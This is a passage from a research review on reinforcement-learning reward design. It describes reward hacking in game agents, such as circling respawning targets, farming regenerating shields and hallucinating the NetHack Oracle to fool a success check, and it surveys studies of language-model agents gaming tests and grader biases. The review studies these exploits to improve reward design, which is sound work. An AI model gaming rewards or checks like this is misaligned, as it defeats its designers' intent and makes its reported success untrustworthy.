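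The score doesn't fully determine an agent's behaviour. In *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the NetHack score hurried down into the dungeon, where new levels brought points and fresh gold, before it was strong enough to survive there. An agent that maximises its average score can make up for many early deaths with a few large hauls, but a team judged by its median score can't, which may explain why they behaved differently.

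The winning program had a median score of 5,300, not far above a beginner's. Human players who win the game average 6.98 million. Hambro and colleagues accept that score generally goes with good play, but suggest that future contests reward a list of achievements instead. *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, replaced the score with an estimate based on how often human players who reached the same dungeon level or experience level went on to win, using the higher of the two figures. *TextQuests* (2025) made a similar change for text adventures, whose scores were meant to reward human players for exploration and cleverness. It counts checkpoints on the way to the ending instead.

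These repairs mostly changed how researchers judge agents. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses the *BALROG* estimate as its main measure of progress in NetHack but still trains on the change in score. Training on the estimate could create a new exploit. People who reach the tenth level have usually prepared for it, but an agent could get the same credit by running straight down the stairs and dying there.

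### Targets and shields that come back

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues describe how Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on the game's score in 2016, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a wide circle, timing its laps to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

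Even a perfect racer would have scored more by circling than by completing the course in the normal way, so more skill at racing would not have stopped the agent from circling. Dharna and colleagues think that a course without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, would probably not have produced this behaviour. A designer who reads only the list of rewards can't see such a problem, because it depends on the map.

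The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. Its designers wanted agents to learn something before winning their first battle, so they rewarded damage, measured as the health or shield points enemy units lost. But the shields of one army, the Protoss, grow back. Agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, let the shields recover, and attack again.

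The designers patched this exploit, but removing the shaped reward did not solve the problem. In early experiments without it, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over the units and fought the battle quite competently, so the agents' reward rose steadily and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The designers had to change how the boundary worked to stop this.

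### Watching the flowers

A reward for novelty seems safer, since an agent should not be able to earn it twice for the same thing. Dharna and colleagues quote an account by Whidden (2024), who trained an agent to play the role-playing game Pokémon Red. His program stored shrunken copies of screens the agent had seen and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none was a close match, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

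The agent soon left its starting room, as Whidden had hoped, but then stayed in one part of the first town. The moving water, flowers and people there kept combining into screens that differed slightly from every stored one, and waiting for the next combination was easier than walking to the next town.

Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. Moving flowers change a small part of the picture, while a new place changes most of it. The agent then explored the rest of the map. But a high threshold could also hide a small change that matters, such as an opened door.

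### What it takes to leave a loop

In all of these games, the agent could repeatedly collect a small reward nearby, while the next step towards the goal was further away. We can calculate how large the reward for that step would have to be to make the agent leave the loop.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the loop pays 1 point every 20 steps. The next real step takes 1,000 steps, during which the agent earns nothing else. If the game never ends, staying in the loop is worth

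$$L = \frac{\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma^{20}}$$

A reward $R$ for the real step is worth $\gamma^{1000}R$ at the start. In some games, taking the real step also ends the loop permanently. A dead StarCraft unit can't regrow its shield, and a boat that finishes the race can't keep circling. In these games, the agent should leave the loop only if $R$ is greater than $L/\gamma^{1000}$. If it can return to the loop afterwards, $R$ only has to exceed $L/\gamma^{1000} - L$.

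| Discount factor | Reward needed if the step ends the loop | Reward needed if the agent can return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 326 | 310 |
| 0.999 | 135 | 85 |
| 0.9999 | 552 | 53 |

Designers often raise the discount factor to make an agent care more about distant goals. This helps if the agent can return to the reward loop after making progress. If progress ends the loop for good, a very patient agent needs a larger reward to move on than an impatient one, because it places more value on the future points it would give up. Raising the discount factor in StarCraft could therefore make agents more likely to keep attacking an enemy's regenerating shields for points instead of killing it.

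### A hallucinated Oracle

Some exploits don't involve a loop. In *Motif*, Klissarov and colleagues used a language model, Llama 2, to create an exploration reward for NetHack. They repeatedly had it choose the more promising of two short game messages, such as "The door opens." They then trained a second network to turn these preferences into a numerical reward.

An agent trained only on this reward killed more monsters, lived longer and even scored higher than one trained on the game's score. The reward didn't directly encourage survival, so the agent's longer life looks partly like an instrumental skill. However, the reward did favour messages about fighting and exploring, which make a character stronger.

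The researchers then added a 50-point task reward for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of episodes (Dharna and colleagues report 40 per cent), but it almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It killed the mold and ate it. While a character hallucinates, the game draws monsters as random other creatures. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. Eventually the monster might look like the Oracle. When it did, the program that tested for success marked the task complete, because it checked only what the screen showed next to the agent.

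The loophole was in this check rather than in the language model's reward. It resembles the phantom crafting table in Minecraft, which the reward program counted as a real one. But an agent with only the task reward never found the trick, presumably because it couldn't survive and explore well enough. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards together can produce bad behaviour that neither produces alone.

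They also tested a version of the task that counts success only when the agent isn't hallucinating. Their method still performed well, though it succeeded less often. To see how sensitive the method was to wording, they rephrased the instructions to the language model without changing the meaning. This accidentally produced an agent that went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The exploit was still possible, so a designer could hardly rely on rewording as a fix. But the result suggests that small differences in what the agent learns early can determine whether it finds the exploit or the intended solution first.

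Most of what the agent did here required competence. It learned to stay alive, to recognise one monster among hundreds, to eat the right corpse and to hold back from a fight. The task did not reward any of these, but each helped the agent collect the 50 points, so they are instrumental skills, like building a shelter. The CoastRunners agent also had to learn when its targets would reappear, and the box surfers in hide-and-seek had to coordinate several unusual moves. A low score on the designer's real goal is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned little.

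### Do stronger agents exploit more?

If exploits take skill, better agents might find more of them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each flawed reward, then measured the results with the reward a designer would have intended. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the intended reward. In four of these, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

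In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a busy highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This let the many cars on the highway move faster, which raised the average speed even though the passengers in the stopped car made no progress.

In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for keeping its plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true measure. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which raised both their reward and their game score. But some agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level, where it can stay in the air without shooting.

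How an agent becomes stronger also matters. Another flawed Riverraid reward gave too little weight to smooth flight. Larger networks did no harm under this reward, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell.

The flawed and true rewards were usually correlated across episodes, even in most of the cases where agents exploited the difference between them. Score and good play are usually correlated in NetHack too. A designer who checks a reward against ordinary games may find a strong correlation and still have a reward that fails under training, because training can lead the agent to unusual situations where a high reward no longer indicates good play.

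Later studies of language models do not consistently find that stronger models cheat more. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests and then ran hidden tests on the programs they wrote. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models, though it never disappeared.

This needn't contradict Pan and colleagues. In *SpecBench*, a correct program passes the visible tests too, so a model that can write one has little to gain from a shortcut. In the traffic simulation, stopping the car earned more reward than merging it, so greater ability made the exploit more likely. Capability seems to make exploits less likely when doing the task as intended can earn full reward, and more likely when the exploit earns more, as in the traffic simulation and CoastRunners.

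Other results are also mixed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that models with up to 14 billion parameters kept exploiting flawed rewards in small grid worlds. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that in one coding environment, exploits appeared only above a certain model size. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games and found that most cheated more as the tasks became harder. This fits the loop calculation, where the nearby reward becomes more attractive as the real step gets farther away.

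An exploit can also fail to appear because the agent never tries it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models with graders that had known biases. The models learned to exploit some of the biases, but in two settings they did not. The paper suggests that the necessary behaviour was too rare for them to discover during the run. A longer run might therefore expose a loophole that no agent has exploited so far.

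### Paying once, or less each time

The most obvious way to fix a loop is to reward each thing only once. If each target in CoastRunners had given a reward only the first time the boat hit it, circling the lagoon would have earned nothing after one lap. The drawback, as with milestone rewards, is that once the agent has collected every reward within reach, it has no further incentive to eat or build a shelter.

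Rewards that shrink with repetition, such as the halving bonus in Simon Says, are a compromise. Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward for each message by $N^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of times it had appeared in the episode. If the first occurrence earns 1 point, 100 occurrences earn a total of 100 points without the division, about 5.2 with $\beta = 1$, and about 1.6 with $\beta = 2$. With halving, the total stays below 2 for any number of occurrences.

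All of these methods need a reliable way to recognise a repeat. The Pokémon program already rewarded each screen only once, but this failed because it counted the same flowers as something new.

### Taking back the reward when progress is lost

A potential-based bonus, the fix for the circling bicycle, would deal with StarCraft's shields more directly. The designer could set the potential to the negative of the enemy's total remaining health and shield points. Suppose an agent strips a 50-point shield three times and lets it recover after the first two. A reward for damage gives the agent 150 points. Without discounting, the potential-based bonus gives 50 for each attack but subtracts 50 for each recovery, so the agent ends up with 50, the same as if it had attacked once.

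The agent can still benefit from early feedback, but it gains nothing by going in circles. However, this kind of bonus sometimes slows learning, as in the four-flag grid, and it can't repair a fault in the main reward. If the best policy under that reward is to circle a lagoon or hallucinate an Oracle, the bonus preserves the exploit.

### Rewards learned from video

A designer can train a model to recognise success instead of writing rewards by hand. Fan and colleagues did this for Minecraft with MineCLIP, a network trained on more than 730,000 YouTube videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP scores how well a 16-frame clip matches a written goal, such as milking a cow, and the agent receives that score as its reward.

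Fan and colleagues compared two versions of MineCLIP, which combine the frames differently, with a hand-written shaped reward and a reward for success alone. A program checked whether the agent had completed each task. The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, average | Hand-written | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
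| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The attention version did about as well as the hand-written reward on some tasks and much better at hunting cows, but it was far worse with sheep. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points for milking a cow.

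Fan and colleagues also report success rates of 98 per cent for laying a carpet and 92 per cent for digging a hole, for which they had no programmed check. They used MineCLIP both to train the agent and to judge its success on these tasks, so if the agent had found a way to look successful without being so, this check would probably have missed it. They found that MineCLIP agreed well with human judges on a subset of tasks, which is reassuring. But the traffic and NetHack examples show why agreement in ordinary cases may not last once an agent trains against the measure.

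### Rewards that a language model rewrites

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4 to write Minecraft rewards as short programs and revise them after each round of training. One copy of the model writes the reward, another checks it for errors, and a third reads records of failed episodes and suggests changes.

In one task, the agent starts deep underground with an iron pickaxe and has up to 60,000 steps to find diamond ore. The first reward was for moving, so the agent walked back and forth. The model changed the reward to favour unvisited places. The agent then kept dying in lava, even though the reward already penalised lost health, so the model added a penalty for keeping lava in view. The agent began staring at the ceiling or the floor, where it could see no lava but could no longer search properly. A third revision limited how far it could look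 up or down. After that, the agent learned to turn left or right when it saw lava and carry on searching.

The penalty makes avoiding lava a rewarded skill here, but a repair like this can create the next exploit. In a reward loop, an agent repeats an action to keep collecting reward. When a penalty applies at every step, the agent instead learns the easiest way to make it stop. Here the agent learned to look away, because that was easier than finding a safe route.

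Li and colleagues also limited the rewards the model could assign to plus or minus 1 point, or nothing, for a final outcome, and plus or minus 0.1, or nothing, for an intermediate step. These limits keep rewards in a range that suits training, but they don't prevent farming. Ten intermediate rewards are worth as much as reaching the goal, and an agent that earned one at every step of an episode would collect 6,000 points.

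On the full task of obtaining a diamond from the start of a new world, their agent succeeded in 36.5 per cent of episodes. That is a higher rate than Baker and colleagues' agent achieved, but the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. The method can also catch exploits only in failed episodes, because the model that looks for problems reads only the last part of those. It could catch the agent pacing back and forth because that agent found no diamonds. An agent that hallucinated its goal would have passed the success check, so its episodes would never have reached the model.

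## Explanations of when unrewarded skills appear

The agent that hallucinated its Oracle and the Crafter agents that sealed themselves in caves both learned unrewarded behaviour that raised their return. The Minecraft agent that earned points for items did not learn to eat or build a shelter, although it kept dying from hunger or at night. Several explanations could account for the difference, but most come from work on mazes, simulated robots and Atari games, so applying them to survival in Minecraft takes some inference.

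### Is a rich world enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A review by Hongzheng Wang, also titled *Reward is Enough*, lists perception, language, social intelligence and imitation among these abilities. Lecture slides from McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment and mention a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. The robot would do better if it could recognise a dirty plate and understand a request to leave the table alone, so in principle perception and language need no separate reward. The argument that a Minecraft agent should learn to eat follows the same reasoning.

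The hypothesis is hard to refute because it is about what agents could learn. If an agent fails to learn a skill, a defender can always reply that it needed a richer world or more training. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless, and objects that its proponents offer no specific evidence. *Reward is not enough* (2022) concludes that reward maximisation neither explains the observations nor provides a useful intellectual framework.

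Other papers examine whether a reward can express every goal. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct response to Silver and colleagues, compares single-number rewards with rewards that have several components. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the current situation. Suppose a designer wants an agent to turn the same way in two rooms and doesn't mind which way. If a reward makes turning left in both rooms and turning right in both rooms equally good, then either turn is as good as the other in each room, so turning left in one and right in the other earns just as much.

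This problem doesn't explain the missing shelter, because a reward for items can make sheltering part of the best policy. A more relevant objection is that a reward determines which behaviour is best, but the learner still has to find that behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* comes close to this point when it calls the effect of reward on learning a critical direction for future work. We can test the hypothesis if we read it as the claim that ordinary training will produce any skill that raises the return. The Minecraft item experiment then counts against it, provided that eating and sheltering did raise the return.

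### Counting the ways to find a skill by chance

Training can't reinforce a skill that the agent never tries. With $A$ actions and an episode of $T$ steps, there are $A^T$ possible sequences of actions. If only one sequence earns a reward, an agent has to try about half of them to have an even chance of finding it. For most games, that would take longer than the age of the universe, yet agents learn many of these games in a few hours.

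Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a measure that explains this. They collected 155 games and game levels, shortening them where necessary so that a program could list every state. For each action, they calculated the expected return if the agent then acted at random until the end of the episode. In about two-thirds of the games, an agent that always chose the action with the highest expected return would play perfectly. This was true of 80 of the 95 games in which PPO found a perfect policy within 5 million steps, but only 24 of the 60 it failed to solve.

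Laidlaw and colleagues turned this finding into a simple algorithm. From the current state, it tries every sequence of $k$ actions, then acts at random until the episode ends. It does this $m$ times for each sequence and averages the returns. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from the next state. The total number of steps it plays is

$$T^2A^k m = T^2A^H, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

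The effective horizon $H$ is the smallest value given by any $k$ and $m$ with which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding the best policy.

A game with four actions and ten steps shows how much the effective horizon, $H$, can vary. There are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of actions. If only one sequence earns a point, and only at the end, the agent needs about half a million episodes to find it, and $H$ is about 10, the full length of the game. If instead every correct action earns a point until the agent's first mistake, after which it can earn nothing, one trial of each action is enough to identify the right one. Both $k$ and $m$ are then 1, so $H$ is also 1, and the agent needs four trials at each of ten steps, or 40 episodes.

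If the game gives all those points only at the last step, the agent still needs only 40 episodes. An agent that starts correctly and then blunders still finishes with more points than one that starts with a mistake. A long delay therefore doesn't necessarily make a skill hard to learn, at least in a game without luck. The agent can learn the skill easily if using it still raises the final score when the agent plays badly afterwards.

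The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway give a more realistic example. With three actions, the worst case is about $10^{25}$ steps of play. Laidlaw and colleagues put the effective horizon at 10.2 or less, which gives an estimate of about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, both needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective-horizon estimate is still more than 100 times too high, but it is far closer than the worst-case figure.

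Across the games that PPO solved, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier measure. With the most favourable cut-off, the effective horizon also predicted correctly for 86 per cent of the games whether PPO would succeed. Guessing success every time would have been right for 61 per cent.

The measure was much worse at predicting the effect of reward shaping. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of 33 small mazes and compared the predicted and actual changes in training time. The correlation was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Shaping typically changed PPO's training time by a factor of about 1.3, while the prediction was typically off by a factor of 2.4, so predicting no change would have been more accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues call these predictions accurate, but the errors seem too large for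 that. They also report good predictions for agents that start from a pretrained policy, where they use that policy in place of random actions.

Nobody has calculated an effective horizon for Crafter or Minecraft. The calculation requires a complete list of states and assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. But we can roughly estimate the odds of finding a shelter by chance. A Crafter agent with a stone, near the end of a short tunnel, can seal itself in by stepping towards the entrance and placing the stone. If it picks from its 17 actions at random, it takes these two in the right order about once in 289 attempts. For Minecraft, suppose, with invented figures, that closing a gap takes ten choices and that the current policy gets each one right a tenth of the time. The agent would then succeed once in ten billion attempts.

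The agent must also stay inside the shelter after building it. A policy that has learned only to gather is likely to mine the wall for more stone. If the agent digs itself out immediately, it gains nothing from the shelter, so it has to discover building and staying inside together.

### Learning from one distant goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found agents that learned from a goal they had never reached, which this account suggests should not happen. The researchers gave a simulated robot arm one example of a finished task, such as a block in the left-hand bin, and no reward, even for success. Other tasks included putting a lid on a box, putting a peg in a hole and, for a different agent, getting through a spiral maze.

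Liu and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains two networks. One maps a state and an action to a vector $\phi(s,a)$, and the other maps a possible future state to a vector $\psi(s_f)$. Training raises the inner product of the two vectors when the future state followed the action in the same episode, and lowers it when the future state was picked at random. The inner product therefore indicates how likely an action is to lead to a particular state, and the policy learns to choose actions with a high inner product for the goal. They trained the policy on many goals but gave it only the single hard goal whenever it acted in the environment.

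An agent acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of any of the arm tasks. The trained agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. By then they had learned to move the hand to different places, then to nudge the object, and finally to pick it up. They also flipped the lid over and pushed the block off in random directions, behaviors with no obvious connection to the goal. Solutions differed between training runs. One agent pushed the block against the side of its bin and flicked it into the other bin, while another picked it up and put it down gently.

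These agents did better than agents trained with the same method on a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals, and far better than agents trained with a hand-written shaped reward and soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. The soft actor-critic agents collected more shaped reward as training went on but rarely reached the goal.

The second comparison is weak evidence against shaping because it changes the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Liu and colleagues note that earlier methods had solved the arm tasks with shaped rewards. A fairer test would add a shaped reward to the contrastive method and see whether the agent learned faster or slower.

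Liu and colleagues expected their method to fail, since an agent that has never reached the goal has no sound basis for estimating which actions lead there. They found that the agent stopped exploring well if a single network replaced the two separate ones. Training the policy only on the hard goal also made the method worse, so the agent wasn't just memorising one task. But they could not explain why the method worked.

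Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, propose that the agent generates a reward of its own. They assume that training makes the list for each action match the average of the lists for the states that follow. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\right]$$

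This has the same form as an ordinary return, with the reward at each step replaced by the similarity between the current state and the goal $g$. At first, the network gives nearly all states similar lists, so they nearly all resemble the goal. Training then separates the states that the agent has visited. The features they all share with the goal fade because they don't help tell those states apart, and unvisited states become more attractive by comparison. Once the agent reaches the goal, training makes the states along the successful path more similar to it, and the agent goes back to the goal.

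Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by changing the lists. When they gave a patch of floor in a maze the same list as the goal, the agent made detours to it, even in episodes where it later reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite list, the agent avoided the room and found another route. The same pattern of exploration appeared without a neural network, in a program that stored a list of numbers for each state of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When the program instead stored a single similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

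So the agent does have a shaping reward, although nobody designed it. But the explanation may not fully cover the original experiment. It relies on scaling every list to the same length, which limits the network's room for information it doesn't need, and Liu and colleagues did not scale theirs. Both studies are also about reaching a particular state, and an agent that earns points for every item it gathers has no such state to aim for.

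Longer tasks are harder for the contrastive method. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, compared it with a version that plans intermediate states between the current state and the goal. The agent heads for the furthest of these that it is likely to reach, and it plans fewer of them as it gets closer to finishing. The two methods were about equally good at stacking two cubes, but the planning version's advantage grew with taller towers. It learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without a designed reward. With a fixed number of intermediate states, it made little progress on the tallest tower.

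These agents trained on a variety of goals, so the result applies only indirectly to learning from a single goal. But Park, Son and colleagues also tested two mazes with one distant goal, and the planning version did better there too. A distant goal can apparently replace hand-made steps in a task with a few stages, but in a longer task the agent still benefits from intermediate steps, even if it works them out itself.

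### Deeper networks

Perhaps some agents fail because their networks are too small to learn complicated skills. Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* by using contrastive reinforcement learning to train networks with 4 to 1,024 layers to move simulated robots to a goal.

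Performance often jumped at a particular network depth. A humanoid robot with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself at the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. In a maze with a wall between the start and the goal, a humanoid with 64 layers still collapsed. With 256 layers, it folded forward and propelled itself over the wall, or sat on it and wormed its way across. The agents received no reward for walking or climbing, so these are unrewarded skills. Climbing over the wall may also count as an exploit if the designer meant the robot to walk around it.

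Deeper networks could help because they learn more from the same experience or because they gather better experience. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues had one network play while a deep and a shallow network learned only from its recorded games. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the player had 32 layers, but both did badly when the player had 4. Greater capacity therefore helped, but it couldn't make up for poor exploration.

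The effect of depth also depended on the algorithm. Soft actor-critic and similar methods gained nothing from more than 4 layers, and sometimes got worse. Contrastive learning from a fixed set of recordings gained little. The depth at which performance jumped varied by task, and nobody can yet predict it, so we can't infer from the study how deep a network would have to be to learn sheltering.

Lack of capacity probably does not explain why the Minecraft agent failed to eat. A network of the same general design had learned to eat by imitating people, so the design could represent the skill even if reward training did not produce it.

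### Memory and worlds that repeat

Some unrewarded skills are ways of gathering information, and they help only if the agent can use what it learns. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, propose that an agent with no exploration bonus will still explore under three conditions: the same situation recurs, the agent remembers earlier rounds, and training gives it credit for benefits that come in later rounds.

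The experiments used three slot machines, each with its own chance of paying out, and a small icy grid where the agent had to find a goal and avoid holes. The machines or the grid stayed the same for a block of rounds and then changed. In the table, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that knew everything in advance. Memory is measured in tokens, the units in which the agent's network reads its record of past actions, observations and rewards.

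| Set-up | Slot machines | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds per block on average, 1,024 tokens of memory | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 rounds per block on average | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 round per block on average | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 128 tokens of memory | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Shortest memory tested (32 tokens for the machines, 64 for the grid) | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No credit for later rounds | About the same as the first row | 0.41 |

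Without repetition or enough memory, the agents did no better than chance. The third condition was not necessary for the slot machines, and on the grid its absence only lowered the score. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's estimates vary with small details of what it remembers. An agent with little experience would therefore switch between machines more or less by accident, while one with plenty of experience would settle on the best machine. The agent's choices did become less random over time, which supports this explanation but does not prove it.

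The agents in this study learned from recordings of random play, which in worlds this small includes every useful action many times. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn when to explore, but it does not show how an agent would find a rare skill such as building a shelter.

Memory could still matter for sheltering. The diamond-trained Minecraft policy's memory covers only a few seconds of play. If the policy walls itself into a dark hole, it can't see the sky and soon has no record of when night fell, so it has no basis for choosing when to come out.

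### Skills learned because they are new

An agent can also acquire skills without a designed reward or a goal. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (Meier and Mujika, 2022) describes a program that generates a series of rewards. The program runs the current policy, then has the agent act at random for a short time. A network is trained to give a high reward to states the agent reached only while acting at random, and a low reward to every state any earlier policy visited. The program then trains a new policy on this reward and repeats the process.

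Meier and Mujika tested the method in a maze where an agent walking at random would need about $7 \times 10^{27}$ episodes to reach the far corner. The program got there after generating roughly 40 rewards. Each new policy kept the previous policy's estimates of which states were valuable, kept most of its network, and began each episode by following it for a while. With all three features, agents learned every reward in the series. When Meier and Mujika removed one, learning stopped after an average of 19 to 29 rewards.

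These results support the idea that agents learn skills just beyond what they can already do. But the skills are rewarded, since the program creates a reward for each one, and they don't have to be useful for anything else. The same method taught a simulated robot to do front flips. In Minecraft, it might reward an agent for sitting in a sealed hole and then for something newer, because nothing in the method favours staying alive.

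### Would sheltering have been worth it?

We need to know whether the missing skills would have increased the agent's return before we can use the Minecraft failure to test these explanations. The earlier shelter calculation assumed that an agent could keep earning reward at the same rate once it was safe. But an agent that just waits for morning earns nothing for a little over eight minutes, or about 9,600 steps.

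Baker and colleagues trained the diamond policy with a discount factor of 0.999. If the later item experiment used the same value, then at dusk, a reward due at dawn was worth about 1/15,000 of its full value. An agent that could gather steadily should then have carried on in the dark, even if it was likely to die within seconds. The agent did not learn to wait out the night, which would have reduced its discounted reward.

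An agent that closed the entrance behind it and went on mining would lose much less, so this argument doesn't apply to every kind of shelter. It also doesn't settle the question of eating. A meal takes a few seconds once the agent has food, but hunger takes many minutes to become dangerous. In Crafter, by contrast, the health penalty reduces the agent's reward as soon as an attack injures it.

### What each explanation predicts

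The table lists one unrewarded skill from each of five experiments. "Yes" means the explanation, taken alone, predicts that the agent will learn or keep the skill. "Incentive" means the skill raises the return, "danger" means the agent often met the threat in training, and "prior experience" means the agent could already perform the skill or had seen people do so. The entries are judgements based on the published descriptions, as none of the experiments was designed to compare the explanations.

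| Explanation | Crafter: sealing itself in | Minecraft item rewards: eating and sheltering | VPT diamond training: placing torches | Simon Says: chopping wood after the bonus for it ends | Hide-and-seek: forts and ramps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Appeared | Did not appear | Rare | Persisted | Appeared |
| Rich world | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to find by chance | Yes | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes | Yes, slowly |
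| One distant goal | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Network capacity | Unclear | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Memory and repetition | Unclear | No for sheltering, unclear for eating | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Incentive | Yes | No for waiting out the night, unclear for eating | Probably no | Yes | Yes |
| Danger | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes, in caves (wrong) | Not relevant | Yes, from opponents |
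| Prior experience | No (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes | No (wrong) |
| Explanations the case can't separate | Rich world, chance, incentive, danger | Chance, memory, incentive, prior experience | Only incentive fits | Rich world, chance, incentive, prior experience | Rich world, chance, incentive, danger |

The distant-goal row is empty because none of these experiments used the contrastive method. Crafter and hide-and-seek show that agents can learn unrewarded skills without human play to copy, but otherwise their results fit almost every explanation. The Simon Says result is even less informative, since it matches the prediction of every explanation that makes one.

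The item experiment is evidence against the view that a rich world or a capable network is enough for unrewarded skills to appear. It doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is correct, because several of them predict the same failure.

Torches are the only case that seems to favour a single explanation, that placing them wasn't worth the agent's time. But this explanation came after the result, and nobody has measured how much torches help the agent. Researchers could check by making the trained agent place torches in half of its episodes and comparing how many diamonds it finds with and without them.

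Comparisons within an experiment are more informative than comparisons between experiments because fewer things differ. In hide-and-seek, small training batches kept agents from learning ramp defence. The difficulty of learning from rare successes can explain this, but incentive and danger can't, because the reward, the world and the opponents' possible moves were the same as with larger batches.

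The diamond experiment includes a similar comparison, between the foundation model and the early-game model. The early-game model's greater success supports the explanation based on prior experience, but it equally supports the explanation based on how easy skills are to find by chance. In the effective horizon calculation, a pretrained policy replaces random play, so the two explanations make the same prediction here.
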